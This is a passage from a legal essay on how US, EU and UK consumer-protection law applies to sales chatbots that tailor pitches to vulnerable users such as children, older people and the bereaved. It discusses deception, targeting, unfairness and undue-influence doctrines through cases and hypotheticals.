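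Congress sided with the critics and in 1980 barred the FTC from issuing rules that restricted children's advertising as unfair. The agency could still bring cases against individual companies. It dropped the proposal in 1981, although its staff still believed that very young children could not evaluate advertising and that only a ban would protect them. The staff could not find a workable ban. Young children watched many of the same programs as everyone else, so a ban broad enough to cover most of the ads they saw would also have kept a great many ads from adults.

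That objection is much weaker for chatbots. A television network could not show a commercial to a father while hiding it from the five-year-old beside him. A company that estimates its users' ages, as OpenAI does, can switch off its sales talk for individual accounts. Some of the estimates will be wrong, and children borrow their parents' accounts, but adults would lose far less than they would have under the 1978 proposal.

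By 2023 the FTC's staff were worried about advertising that children could not easily distinguish from entertainment, such as influencers' videos and branded games. In *Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media*, they advised companies to keep ads clearly separate from other content. They also recommended spoken and written disclosures when a product appears, but recognized that these may not work for younger children. The paper is guidance and creates no new rule. A labeled ad below a chatbot's answer is closer to what the staff advised than a product recommendation within the answer.

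### Why age alone does not prove vulnerability

The FTC listed "the elderly" next to children, but the reasoning in *Ideal Toy* does not apply very well to older people because a 75-year-old, unlike a five-year-old, has a lifetime of experience with advertising.

*A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt* (Asp, Manzel and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2010 survey that found that 20% of Americans aged 65 or over had been victims of financial fraud. This figure does not show whether older people are easier to deceive, because swindlers may approach them more often for their savings.

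*The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Purchase Intent* (Koestner, Hedgcock and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment by Natalie Denburg and colleagues that dealt with this question more directly. Denburg's team first gave older adults the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game with four decks. Two decks pay small rewards but make money over time, while the other two pay large rewards but lose money. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, tend to play the game badly.

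Denburg's team then showed deceptive and honest ads to older people who had played well, older people who had played badly, and adults aged 26 to 55 who had played well. The three groups responded similarly to the honest ads. When the ads were deceptive, the older people who had played badly misunderstood more and were more willing to buy. The older people who had played well did about as well as the younger adults, so it would be wrong for a seller or regulator to assume that all older people are gullible.

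Asp and colleagues tested whether the brain region itself matters. They recruited 18 patients with damage to it, 21 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 10 healthy people. Everyone read a booklet of eight ads based on ones the FTC had found misleading, and then answered questions from memory. One ad, for example, promised luggage of "American Quality," though it came from Mexico and had only been inspected in Tennessee. Two of the ads were fillers, and three of the other six ended with a disclaimer that contradicted the misleading claim.

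The researchers scored belief from 1 to 7, with lower scores meaning more belief. The patients with damage to the region averaged 3.89, compared with 5.25 for the other patients and 5.10 for the healthy participants. Since the middle of the scale is 4, the first group was more undecided than convinced. But these patients were the most willing to buy, and they still believed the claims more than the others did when an ad carried a disclaimer. The researchers detected no relationship between age and belief. But the study had only 49 participants and didn't compare young and old people, so it is much better evidence about brain damage than about aging.

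Koestner and colleagues then scanned the brains of 28 healthy people aged 62 to 88 while they looked at three deceptive and three honest ads for 20 seconds each. In the 13 who had played the card game badly, activity in the region was less closely related to what they wanted to buy than in the 15 who had played well. Yet the two groups understood the claims about equally well, scoring 4.46 and 4.61 out of 7, and were almost equally willing to buy. The published averages appear to combine deceptive and honest ads, which could have hidden a difference like the one Denburg found, so the study neither confirms nor refutes her result.

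Researchers also disagree about how often older people do poorly on the card game. *Iowa Gambling Task with non-clinical participants* describes mixed results, including one study that found no difference between people aged 18 to 25 and people aged 65 to 88. *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices*, a review of decision neuroscience, nevertheless concludes that older adults are more sensitive to deceptive advertising. It also reports that they tend to believe claims more when they are repeated, and may remember a claim as true a few days after learning that it is false. If so, one correction may not undo a false claim that a chatbot has repeated to an older customer every day for a month.

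Some American states consider age when they set penalties. Florida's consumer protection law allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for a willful violation, and up to $15,000 if the victim is 60 or older. California lets courts add up to $2,500 per violation against people aged 65 or over, and requires them to consider whether the seller knew or should have known that it was directing its conduct at older people. These laws are easier to defend than a presumption that older people are gullible, because they apply only after a court has found a violation and because an older person may have less time to earn back the money. A company whose chatbot has recorded a customer's age will find it harder to claim that it did not know it was dealing with an older person.

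### Europe's clause on vulnerable consumers

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) has a rule much like the American one. Under Article 5(2), courts judge a practice directed at a particular group by its effect on the average member of that group. Article 5(3) can also protect vulnerable people whom the trader did not target.

Article 5(3) of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies when a practice is likely to materially distort the economic behavior "only of a clearly identifiable group" of consumers. These consumers must be particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader must be reasonably able to foresee this. A practice materially distorts behavior if it impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision enough to change that decision. If these conditions hold,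 a court takes the perspective of the average member of the group, but it must still decide whether the practice was unfair.

The word "only" in Article 5(3) may leave some harmful practices uncovered. Suppose a chatbot selling burglar alarms exaggerates the crime in a customer's neighborhood. If this frightens almost nobody except older people living alone, Article 5(3) applies. If it would also sway the average consumer, the ordinary standard applies. But it might frighten most older people and a fair number of younger ones without affecting the average consumer. The trader could then argue that neither standard applies, even though the practice harms more people than in the first example.

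Ondrejová (2025), in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC*, points out that the "clearly identifiable" condition is also hard to apply, because nobody can say exactly when childhood ends or old age begins. A chocolate ad with cartoon characters may be aimed at children or at anyone who likes chocolate. Ondrejová, a law professor at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, explains that the foreseeability condition limits liability by requiring traders to take only reasonable precautions. Some people will misunderstand even the most honest sales message, and a trader does not have to plan for all of them.

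A chatbot can make the foreseeability condition easier to satisfy. A company that prints a leaflet about alarms may not know who will read it, but if a customer tells its chatbot that she is 82, lives alone and has not slept since a break-in next door, the company can hardly claim that her reaction was unforeseeable.

The sentence in Article 5(3) that preserves advertising exaggeration applies to vulnerable consumers too. Ondrejová doubts that they can always tell exaggeration from deception, and thinks it depends on why they are vulnerable. She cites a 2003 case in the EU's Court of Justice for the view that even a vulnerable consumer is not a "fool," and will not take a slogan about eating apples as a promise that he will never need a doctor. But the Czech Supreme Administrative Court held in 2010 that the permissible degree of exaggeration depends on the people the advertising may affect,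 including their age and their ability to detect it. That is a sensible way to reconcile the article's protection of vulnerable consumers with its allowance for exaggeration. Sellers could exaggerate only where the average member of the group would recognize the exaggeration.

The same court has been particularly protective of sick people. In two 2014 rulings, it said that they are less critical than healthy people of ads promising a cure for their disease, and more likely to believe them. This is close to the FTC's view of the terminally ill, but it also covers less serious illnesses. Ondrejová notes that an Italian authority had extended similar protection to people in pain.

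### Whether a person's circumstances count

Article 5(3) lists infirmity, age and credulity, but does not mention grief, debt or unemployment. The European Commission's 2021 guidance treats the listed characteristics as examples, which leaves room for such situations. Ondrejová argues that the list is complete, because the directive is meant to make the law uniform across the EU and national courts may not add to it. In her view, financial distress or unemployment does not make a person vulnerable under the article if they otherwise meet the standard of the average consumer.

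Her own examples make the disagreement smaller than it sounds. She treats recent bereavement as a kind of infirmity, and cites a 2015 Czech ruling that arranging a funeral impairs people's ability to decide. An unemployed person may be credulous toward a financial adviser or a prospective employer. Her categories also include foreigners, pet owners with a sick animal, and people whose boiler has broken down. If "infirmity" and "credulity" can be read this broadly, a closed list excludes very little. The boundaries would then depend mostly on whether the group is clearly identifiable and its reaction foreseeable.

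The United Kingdom has settled the question by statute. Out-Law News (2024) reported that the country's earlier regulations referred to age, physical or mental health, and credulity. Section 247 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, in force since April 6, 2025, adds "the circumstances they are in" and makes clear that the list is not exhaustive. It also omits the directive's requirements that the group be "clearly identifiable" and that the practice affect only that group. The seller of burglar alarms therefore could not defend itself by arguing that it had also frightened people outside the group.

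Another section of the Act keeps the familiar rule for practices directed at a particular group. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the law, explains both rules in its guidance, *Unfair commercial practices*. Ads during a children's program or inside a game that children play are directed at children, or perhaps their parents. Bereavement, divorce or losing a job can also make people vulnerable. If an ad offers training to people who have recently lost their jobs, the CMA says a court would probably judge it from the perspective of someone in that position.

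Under section 247, the group must be particularly vulnerable to being led by the practice into a decision it would not otherwise have made, so not every sale to a grieving person is suspect. A widow who asks a chatbot for a phone charger probably needs no more protection than anyone else, but she may need much more if the chatbot suggests an expensive memorial package an hour after she has told it about the death.

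Both systems also place an absolute ban on directly urging children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it, though neither bans all advertising to children. The CMA's example of an unlawful appeal is a comic book ad that tells children to "ask your mum to buy it." The same message from a chatbot to a ten-year-old would be banned even if the comic was excellent and the message changed no one's decision.

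For practices outside that list, the British test of foreseeability is objective. A company is responsible for what it could reasonably have expected, even if nobody there thought of it, so not having read the chat logs is a weak defense. The CMA advises traders to check how their practices affect vulnerable groups and to keep evidence of those checks. The operator of a sales chatbot could adapt the mattress test before launch, leaving out a recent death instead of a bad hip.

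## Whether a single user can count as a target audience

The target-audience rule covers groups, but there is an argument for applying it to one person. Regulators judge a sales message by the audience the seller aims it at. A seller who tailors a message to one person is aiming it at her, so regulators should judge it by its effect on her in the state she was in when she read it.

If this is right, it solves much of the problem with puffery. A company that told a lonely man its companion app was "the best friend you'll ever have" could not defend the phrase by pointing out that most people would laugh at it. But every step of the argument needs some qualification, especially the conclusion.

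### How small an audience can be

The FTC has long considered whom a seller was addressing. In *Horizon* (1981), a land-sales case, it judged written and spoken claims by the "sophistication and understanding of the persons to whom they were directed." Salespeople usually speak to one customer or a few at a time, so the rule isn't confined to mass advertising. Yet in *Grolier* (1978), an encyclopedia-sales case, the agency wrote that even a sales presentation should be judged by the impression it would make on "the general populace." The FTC cited both cases in its 1983 statement without reconciling them.

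*Kirchner* doesn't seem to rule out an audience of one. The FTC refused to protect an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of the people an advertiser addresses, such as the few who think all Danish pastry is made in Denmark. But suppose a customer tells the chatbot of a bakery in Ohio that her mother came from Copenhagen and that she wants pastry flown in from Denmark. The chatbot replies, "You'll love our Danish pastry," and she believes it comes from Denmark. The FTC thought this mistake too silly to correct, but it isn't silly given what she had asked for. She is also the only person who read the reply, so she can't be an unrepresentative part of its audience.

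Under the FTC's rule, a claim can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers "in the relevant class," so a great deal depends on who is in that class. Suppose a shop has 100,000 customers, and 2,000 of them would take the phrase "a little miracle for your migraines" literally. If the shop prints the phrase in a leaflet for everyone, it misleads 2% of its readers, and the claim may not count as deceptive. If the shop's chatbot selects those 2,000 and uses the phrase only with them, it misleads everyone who sees it, even though the same people lose the same money as they would with the leaflet.

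This is probably the best American version of the argument, because it doesn't require a regulator to treat one customer as an audience. It also suits an agency that prefers to pursue patterns of deception. But the 2,000 customers may have nothing in common except that the phrase works on them.

The FTC also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it. In *Kirchner*, it was worried about people who misunderstand "even a scrupulously honest claim." A bakery is not being scrupulously honest if it tells its chatbot to stress the word "Danish" to anyone who wants imported pastry. The presumption would protect a customer who took the word to mean the pastry was imported, even if hardly anyone else would, but it requires evidence that someone at the bakery intended her to think so.

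### Whether a chatbot aims at anyone

A chatbot can reply to one person without tailoring the reply to her, just as a shop assistant can give every customer the same answer. The labeled ads in ChatGPT fall somewhere between a billboard and a personal pitch, because they are chosen for one user's conversation but not written for it.

A better test is whether some fact about the user changed the message. The bakery's chatbot has singled the customer out if it mentions Denmark only after she has mentioned her mother. If it praises its Danish pastry to everyone who asks about breakfast, it has not singled her out, but its answer to her question is still misleading and the bakery may still be liable.

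A company might reply that it aimed at nobody, because it only told its system to increase sales and the system worked out what to say to whom. Lauren Willis (2020) argues in *Deception by Design* that if deceiving customers is profitable, a system that optimizes only for profit will inevitably deceive them, even if no human designed it to. The company can still be liable without intent, but a regulator loses some of its most persuasive evidence, such as a manager's email asking for a misleading ad, and can no longer rely on the presumption about intended interpretations.

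It would be sensible to judge targeting by what the system does. If a chatbot reliably makes different claims to bereaved customers than to others, its operator is targeting bereaved customers, whatever anyone at the company intended.

### Whose reaction counts

Even if one person can be an audience, the seller is not necessarily responsible for whatever she happened to believe. The FTC considers a reasonable member of the target group, and European courts consider an average one. In a group of one, that member can only be the person herself. Taken literally, the argument would therefore make sellers liable for even unusual misreadings, such as a mattress customer taking "sleep like a baby" to mean that he would wake every three hours.

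A more workable standard would be based on how an ordinary person would have reacted in the customer's circumstances, as far as the seller knew them. It would still require reasonableness and drop only the assumption that every reader is in a typical situation. It also fits the FTC's existing wording, which refers to a consumer acting reasonably "in the circumstances." The customer's wish for imported pastry would count because she had told the chatbot about it, but the man's private theory about babies would not.

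Companies could also use a single-person standard against customers. The FTC judges a drug ad for doctors by what doctors know, so a company could argue that a customer understood an exaggeration because its profile of her shows she is skeptical and well informed. She would have trouble disputing a profile she had never seen. A single-person standard would be safer if it supplemented the ordinary one instead of replacing it, so that a claim that would mislead a typical consumer stayed unlawful no matter who received it.

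### How a regulator would prove it

Willis's main concern is evidence. To show that an ordinary ad is misleading, a regulator can ask a judge to read it as a reasonable consumer would, have an expert study how test subjects respond, or run a randomized experiment to measure how many people it deceives. All of these methods require a specific text and a group of people who resemble its readers.

Tailoring undermines both requirements, so deception becomes harder to prove as targeting becomes more precise. Companies increasingly direct their messages at segments so narrow and unintuitive that researchers cannot recruit matching subjects. They may also send each message when the recipient is most likely to respond, and nobody can recreate that moment in a laboratory or a courtroom. A message may have thousands of versions, too many to test even a representative sample.

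Chatbots make part of this easier because a conversation, unlike an online ad, records what the customer said she wanted, what the chatbot replied and often how she understood it. If she writes, "Great, my mother would have loved something from home," a regulator doesn't need a survey to establish what she thinks she is buying. But the regulator would have to obtain the record first, and the record won't show that she was crying or had been awake for two days unless she mentioned it.

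Willis suggests two ways for courts to adapt existing law. When customers hold false beliefs about something important to a purchase, courts could presume that the business that profited was the source of those beliefs, and let the business prove otherwise. Or they could treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair, whatever its source. Under either approach, a regulator could ask the bakery's customers where they thought the pastry came from, without having to identify the sentence that misled each of them.

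This is attractive because it replaces thousands of questions about individual conversations with one question about all customers. It would also give the bakery a reason to have its chatbot mention Ohio. But the second version could hold a small shop responsible for a misconception it neither created nor noticed, and customers may not remember exactly what they believed when they paid.

### Europe's single-person benchmark

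The main obstacle in European law is the word "group." The UCPD lets a court take the perspective of an average group member when a practice is "directed to a particular group of consumers," and one person is not normally a group. Section 247 of Britain's 2024 Act also refers to "a group of consumers."

The EU's Court of Justice seemed to come close to the question in *Nemzeti* (2015), where a Hungarian cable company gave a subscriber a wrong date. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde (2021), in *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication*, cite the case as confirmation that the directive covers one-to-one practices, including messages personalized for a single consumer. The case shows that a message to one customer can break the rules. But a wrong date would mislead almost anyone, so the case leaves open whether a court should judge such a message from that particular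 customer's perspective.

The Dutch consumer regulator took the view in 2020 that an individual could be the target group when a company personalized its marketing for that individual. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde doubted this in an article published on November 8, 2021, because the directive requires an actual group. The European Commission sided with the regulator seven weeks later.

The Commission's *Guidance on the interpretation and application of Directive 2005/29/EC* (2021) explains that authorities can adapt the benchmark to the group a practice targets. If the practice is highly personalized, they can adopt the perspective of the one person it was personalized for. One of its examples of exploiting vulnerability is a trader who detects that a teenager is in a fragile mood because of events in his private life, and uses this to show him emotional ads at a particular moment. If a court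 considered the ads from that teenager's perspective, the trader could not defend them by arguing that another teenager might have ignored them.

The Commission's guidance is the clearest official support for treating one user as an audience, but it is only guidance. The Commission acknowledges that only the directive's text has legal force and that binding interpretations must rest on that text and the Court's rulings. It does not explain how an individual can be a "group," or how much personalization is enough to make one user an audience. A sales pitch that a chatbot bases on what the user has confided in it would be a strong candidate, while an ad chosen because the user lives in Lyon probably would not.

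Even if courts follow the Commission, authorities will have trouble applying the benchmark. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde point out that a company may combine several demographic characteristics with a person's past behavior, or automatically test different messages until one works on her. Nobody at the company needs to know which trait made her susceptible. The directive doesn't generally require companies to disclose that a message is personalized, so she may not realize she has anything to complain about.

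Duivenvoorde (2023), in *Consumer Protection in the Age of Personalised Marketing*, concludes that the directive needs a complete redesign because its benchmarks were built for mass media. He discusses a proposal by Natali Helberger and colleagues to make companies prove that their data-driven marketing is fair, but thinks it would be truly effective only if lawmakers first changed the underlying rules. If courts still judge fairness by its effect on a sensible average consumer, a company can often meet the burden of proof by showing that such a consumer would have resisted the marketing.

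### A more realistic average consumer

In practice, European courts seldom depart from the average-consumer benchmark. A footnote in *Not All Consumers Are the Same*, an article on EU consumer law, calls it "a safe assumption" that the benchmarks for targeted and vulnerable groups do not apply. A more realistic idea of the average consumer might therefore protect more people than a special rule for individuals.

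The Court of Justice took a step in this direction in *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about an Italian lender that sold loans together with insurance. It accepted that cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgment) can impair even an average consumer's decisions. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call this "a cautious update." A company can no longer assume that the law's average consumer is perfectly rational, so a chatbot that presses users to decide before they have thought about a price might now be easier to challenge.

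CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, argues that the average-consumer benchmark needs no fundamental revision. It suggests that lawmakers clarify recent rulings, for example in the introductory text of the planned Digital Fairness Act. But the *Compass Banca* ruling helps mainly with weaknesses that most people share. If a chatbot finds that one man spends freely whenever it mentions his late brother, no account of the average consumer will cover that tactic.

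### Whether sellers can foresee a person's weaknesses

Sellers can reasonably object that they cannot know what every customer is going through. That objection is weaker when the seller's own records reveal the vulnerability, as with the burglar alarms. Even then, Strycharz and Duivenvoorde expect authorities to struggle to prove that the seller could have foreseen it.

Goanta (2026) makes a better form of the objection in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability*, arguing that profiling is too unreliable to justify legal consequences for individuals. A profile that is good enough for selling may not be good enough for liability. Suppose that 5% of users are lonely, and that a company's software can pick out a group in which 20% are. The software may be very profitable because lonely users are four times as common in that group, but it is still wrong about four out of five of the people it selects,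 so it would be a stretch to say that the company knew any one of them was lonely.

In conversations, users often state the relevant fact themselves, as when someone writes "my wife died on Tuesday", so the chatbot has little to infer. The single-person benchmark is therefore most convincing when it relies on what the user has told the chatbot. When a company relies on guesses, it makes more sense to look at how the message affected the whole group it selected.

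The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2026), a data policy think tank, raises the related problem that vulnerability is "highly subjective" and changes over time. It also warns that laws built on a broad notion of vulnerability could conflict with data minimization, the principle that companies should collect no more personal data than they need. A shop that had to adjust its sales talk to each customer's state of mind would have an excuse to investigate it. A rule that applied only to facts the shop already had, or used in its pitch, would avoid most of this problem. Some careless sellers would escape that rule, but the ordinary rules on foreseeable groups would still apply to them.

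### Whether the rule would be too uncertain

Goanta also asks how businesses could know what the law required if their obligations varied from one customer to the next. Courts in different EU countries would probably reach different conclusions about similar people, which would defeat one purpose of a common directive.

Some of this uncertainty has long existed in law. Goanta herself describes how Roman courts used good faith to correct unjust results in particular cases, and how German courts still do something similar. In fraud cases, as in the Donegal sweater example, courts can consider what a seller knows about one buyer's peculiarities. A rule can also be the same for everybody even if its results differ. For example, "Do not use a customer's bereavement to sell her something" is no harder to understand than "do not lie about the price."

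Treating all customers alike may be harder with a chatbot, because a language model's answer can depend on everything a user has written, so a shop can't simply switch tailoring off. It could tell its chatbot not to use deaths, illnesses or debts to sell, and then check whether mentioning one of them changes the pitch. A large company can afford to do this thoroughly, but a florist who rents a chatbot by the month probably can't.

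For the florist, a few categorical rules would be more useful than an individual standard. Goanta is right that children, people with addictions and people with few digital skills will always need such rules, and that personalized protection could draw attention away from them. OpenAI's policy of keeping ads away from conversations about mental health is similar in that it doesn't require anyone to decide how fragile a particular user is.

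### If everyone is vulnerable

*Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) makes the most ambitious case for individual protection. It describes "digital vulnerability" as a universal condition of consumers in digital markets and attributes it largely to their relationship with companies that collect data about them, run experiments on them and can change what each of them sees. A company can build a "persuasion profile," a set of estimates of which methods of influence work best on a particular person, even if that person is well educated and in good spirits.

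Goanta objects that "if anyone is vulnerable online, that means nobody is vulnerable." A category that includes the pharmacist, the ten-year-old and the widower does not help a regulator decide whom to protect first. Helberger and colleagues discuss similar criticisms, including the political theorist Alyson Cole's complaint that such a broad concept can obscure the needs of specific groups.

They reply by distinguishing potential from actual vulnerability. They borrow an example from the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie and colleagues, who point out that all fertile women of childbearing age are potentially vulnerable to dangerous complications in childbirth. Whether a pregnant woman is actually in danger depends on her health, her income, how far she lives from a hospital and other factors. Similarly, everybody has some weakness that a company could exploit, but people differ in what their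 weakness is, how serious it is and how well they can resist.

This answers the objection that the theory treats everyone alike, but it does not quite show that the theory can set a benchmark, because a court still has to decide whether this person was vulnerable to this message. The theory is more useful as a reason to regulate what companies do with persuasion profiles. Helberger and colleagues argue that a company that holds such profiles makes its customers potentially vulnerable to manipulation, even if it isn't using the profiles yet. A regulator could act on that without deciding whether any particular customer was vulnerable.

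They also recognize that a benchmark does little by itself. In their view, the vulnerable consumer in current European law is only "a vantage point from which commercial practices can be assessed." Apart from a few specific bans, selling to vulnerable people is not legally unfair in itself. If a chatbot offers a widow a memorial package and describes it accurately and completely, a court can assess the offer from her perspective and still find that nobody deceived her.

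## American law on taking advantage of a consumer without saying anything false

Suppose the widow's chatbot belongs to a shop that sells memorial goods. The shop has told it to wait until bereaved customers begin to reminisce before making a sales offer, because they spend more then. The widow asks it for help with thank-you notes for the funeral flowers and ends up writing several paragraphs about her husband. The chatbot then offers her a $900 package of an engraved urn, a video tribute and a memorial website, and describes all of it accurately.

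Deception law does little to help her. She knows what she is buying, who is selling it and what it costs, and "a beautiful way to remember him" is only an opinion. She does not know why the offer came when it did, but a seller's silence is not always deceptive. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC decided that a tractor maker had acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by failing to warn farmers properly that hot fuel could shoot out if they loosened the fuel cap.

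### When hidden selling is itself deceptive

Some sales talk is deceptive because it hides that it is sales talk, even though every sentence about the product is true. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) describes a bookseller who mailed an ad that looked like a review torn from a magazine. Each copy carried a sticky note with the recipient's first name and the message "Try this. It works! J."

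The policy also covers what the agency calls misleading door openers. A seller who gets a customer's attention by deception may break the law even if he tells the truth later. When encyclopedia salesmen in the 1970s got into people's homes by posing as survey researchers, the FTC ordered their company to have them show a card stating their purpose before they went in. A companion app that opens a sales script with "just checking in on you tonight" could have the same problem.

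The FTC applies this reasoning to search engines too. People expect impartial results, so a search engine deceives them if it hides that someone paid for a result. A secretly sponsored recommendation in a chatbot's answer seems little different. But the widow is on a shop's website and knows the shop wants to sell her things, so her case needs a different rule.

### Injury from a product that works

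Congress wrote the unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994, based on a policy statement the agency had issued in 1980. The statement lists "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers" among the practices that interfere with free choice. That wording might cover the widow's case, but the example given is the sale of fraudulent cures to cancer patients, which is also deceptive.

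The test first requires substantial injury. Under the 1980 statement, emotional harm ordinarily does not count, so her case depends on the $900. The shop will reply that she lost nothing, because she received goods worth $900.

*International Harvester* helps the widow a little. In that case, the FTC wrote that free consumer choice was "the touchstone" and that it did not look for evidence that the product people chose was worse than the alternatives. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, quotes this passage in *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025* (Mufarrige, 2025). He also quotes a 1934 Supreme Court opinion that the public is entitled to get what it chooses, even if the choice is "dictated by caprice, or by fashion, or perhaps by ignorance." So the widow may buy an expensive urn for purely sentimental reasons,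 and a regulator cannot call that an injury just because it thinks urns are a waste of money.

A better measure of the injury would be the purchases that customers would not have made without the tactic. Suppose 12% of 10,000 bereaved customers buy the package when the chatbot waits for them to reminisce before offering it, and 7% buy it when the offer appears on the order page. The tactic has produced 500 extra sales worth $450,000. Some of those 500 customers will be glad they bought the package, so the injury is less than $450,000. The regulator would need refund requests or a survey to estimate it.

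A practice can be unfair even if each consumer loses only a little. In *Orkin* (1988), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit upheld an unfairness case against a pest-control company that had raised the annual fees on 207,000 contracts promising a fixed price. Orkin collected more than $7 million from the increases, though each customer lost little in a year.

### Avoiding influence that nobody notices

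The shop's best argument is that the widow could have closed the window without buying. She read the price and clicked "buy," whereas many of the FTC's unfairness cases involve companies that charged people without their consent or hid a danger from them.

In *Orkin*, the court explained that consumers can avoid an injury if they have reason to anticipate it and a means of avoiding it. A user who does not notice a sales tactic has a means of avoiding the injury but may have no reason to anticipate it, and experiments suggest that few users notice when a chatbot steers them. In *International Harvester*, every farmer knew how to leave a fuel cap alone, but the FTC thought it also mattered whether farmers understood why they needed to. Likewise, the widow knows how to leave a chat, but she does not know that the shop chose this moment because she is less likely to leave.

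That argument is reasonable, but it could apply too broadly. Supermarkets put chocolate by the checkout, and most shoppers never think about why. If every unnoticed influence counted as unavoidable, much ordinary retailing would meet this part of the test. The argument is more persuasive when the seller uses private information the customer gave it for another purpose, because she has had no chance to learn to expect that.

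Telling the customer about the shop's use of AI might help her. PolicyRisk's *Petition To Require AI Disclosure* (2026) describes a request for an FTC rule that would make companies disclose when they use AI for commercial profiling and price manipulation. But such a rule could also help the shop, which would argue that anyone who had read the notice could have avoided the sale.

Customers can also limit an injury afterward. If the shop let her cancel within 60 days at no cost, it would have a much better defense, but it would lose many of the sales that depended on her mood. An FTC rule gives people three days to cancel many door-to-door purchases, but it does not cover sales made entirely online, even if the buyer was at home.

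### What the tailoring is good for

Finally, the injury must outweigh the benefits to consumers and competition. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, reports evidence of such benefits from an FTC workshop. In one study, shoppers returned fewer products when a site personalized what it offered them, and personalized marketing nearly doubled the revenue of smaller and niche sellers. Because these benefits are substantial, a regulator that challenged personalization in general would probably lose.

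A regulator could avoid this difficulty by challenging only the instruction to wait for customers to reminisce. The chatbot could still use what the widow has written to suggest a smaller urn or a cheaper video, so most of the benefits of tailoring would remain. The instruction itself has less obvious benefits, though a few customers may be grateful for the reminder.

### Abusive conduct, undue influence and unconscionability

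Congress adopted a standard that fits exploitation better in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but only for loans, bank accounts and other consumer financial products. Under that law, a company's conduct is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand the product's terms. It is also abusive to take "unreasonable advantage" of any of the following:

- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
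- the consumer's inability to protect her own interests in choosing or using the product
- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in her interests

None of this requires a false statement, and a regulator does not have to prove that the consumer could not have avoided the harm or that the harm outweighed any benefits. If the memorial shop's chatbot offered the widow a high-interest loan for the urn, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau or a state attorney general could argue that the lender took advantage of her inability to protect herself. A lender whose chatbot promised to find "the loan that's right for you" would have trouble arguing that she should not have relied on it. The law does not say how much advantage is "unreasonable." The urn is not a financial product, so the standard would not apply if she paid cash.

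Undue influence is an older ground for canceling a contract. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts defines it as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies her in assuming he will not act against her welfare. A grieving customer has no such relationship with a shop she found an hour ago, but a lonely man who has talked to a companion app every evening for a year may have a better claim.

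California courts may also consider how the persuasion took place. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), police had arrested, questioned and booked a teacher, who had not slept for forty hours when the superintendent and the principal came to his apartment and persuaded him to resign on the spot. The California Court of Appeal let his case go ahead and listed typical signs of excessive persuasion, which include an unusual time or place, insistence on finishing at once, several persuaders against one person, and no one to advise that person.

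A sales chat at two in the morning can have several of these features, and it may include an offer that expires in ten minutes. But the chatbot isn't physically present, and the customer can ask her sister before she replies. Even if she wins in court, she mainly gets a refund for returning the urn, and that will rarely cover a lawyer's fees.

Unconscionability mostly concerns the terms of a contract. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), a store sold goods on installment to a mother of seven who lived on $218 a month. If she missed a payment, the contract let the store take back almost everything she had ever bought there. A federal appeals court in Washington held that such a contract could be unenforceable if the buyer had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favored the seller. The widow's urn came at a fair price on ordinary terms, so this doctrine would probably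 not help her.

Some states apply the word "unconscionable" to conduct as well as contract terms. Texas consumer law prohibits taking advantage of a consumer's "lack of knowledge, ability, experience, or capacity" to a grossly unfair degree, if the consumer suffers as a result. Consumers can sue under this law themselves. A Texas court would have to decide whether grief reduces a person's capacity, and the "grossly unfair" standard is hard to meet.

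### What the FTC has said and done

In a 2023 post about chatbots and consumer trust, FTC staff described something close to the widow's case. They warned companies against taking advantage of "unearned human trust" and mentioned ads customized to specific people. They wrote that manipulation, which generally means influence that bypasses or weakens someone's reasoning, can be unfair or deceptive when it causes people to act "contrary to their intended goals." Even this wording may not cover the widow, because she intended to write thank-you notes and buying an urn does not stop her from writing them.

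The post was still online in November 2025, but it was never binding and is a poor guide to what the agency will do now. In his 2025 speech, Mufarrige promised to enforce existing law without creating new law through "settlement, blog post, or policy statement." He gave three principles: people know better than the government which products suit them, markets seldom respond well to top-down solutions, and enforcement needs rigorous economic analysis. On privacy, he would use Section 5 only where consumer choice is undermined or where evidence satisfies the unfairness test. He was giving his own views in both speeches, though the agency's decisions have been consistent with them.

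In December 2025, for example, the FTC canceled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews in bulk. According to Mufarrige, the agency had not shown in its original complaint that injury was likely and had ignored the benefits of AI. For a complaint about the memorial shop, the FTC would need numbers like the invented ones above, and would have to get them from the shop.

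Children are the main exception to this restraint, since Mufarrige is willing to apply the unfairness test to practices that harm them. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character Technologies, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers, including how the companies test for and monitor harmful effects. The order is part of a study and does not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

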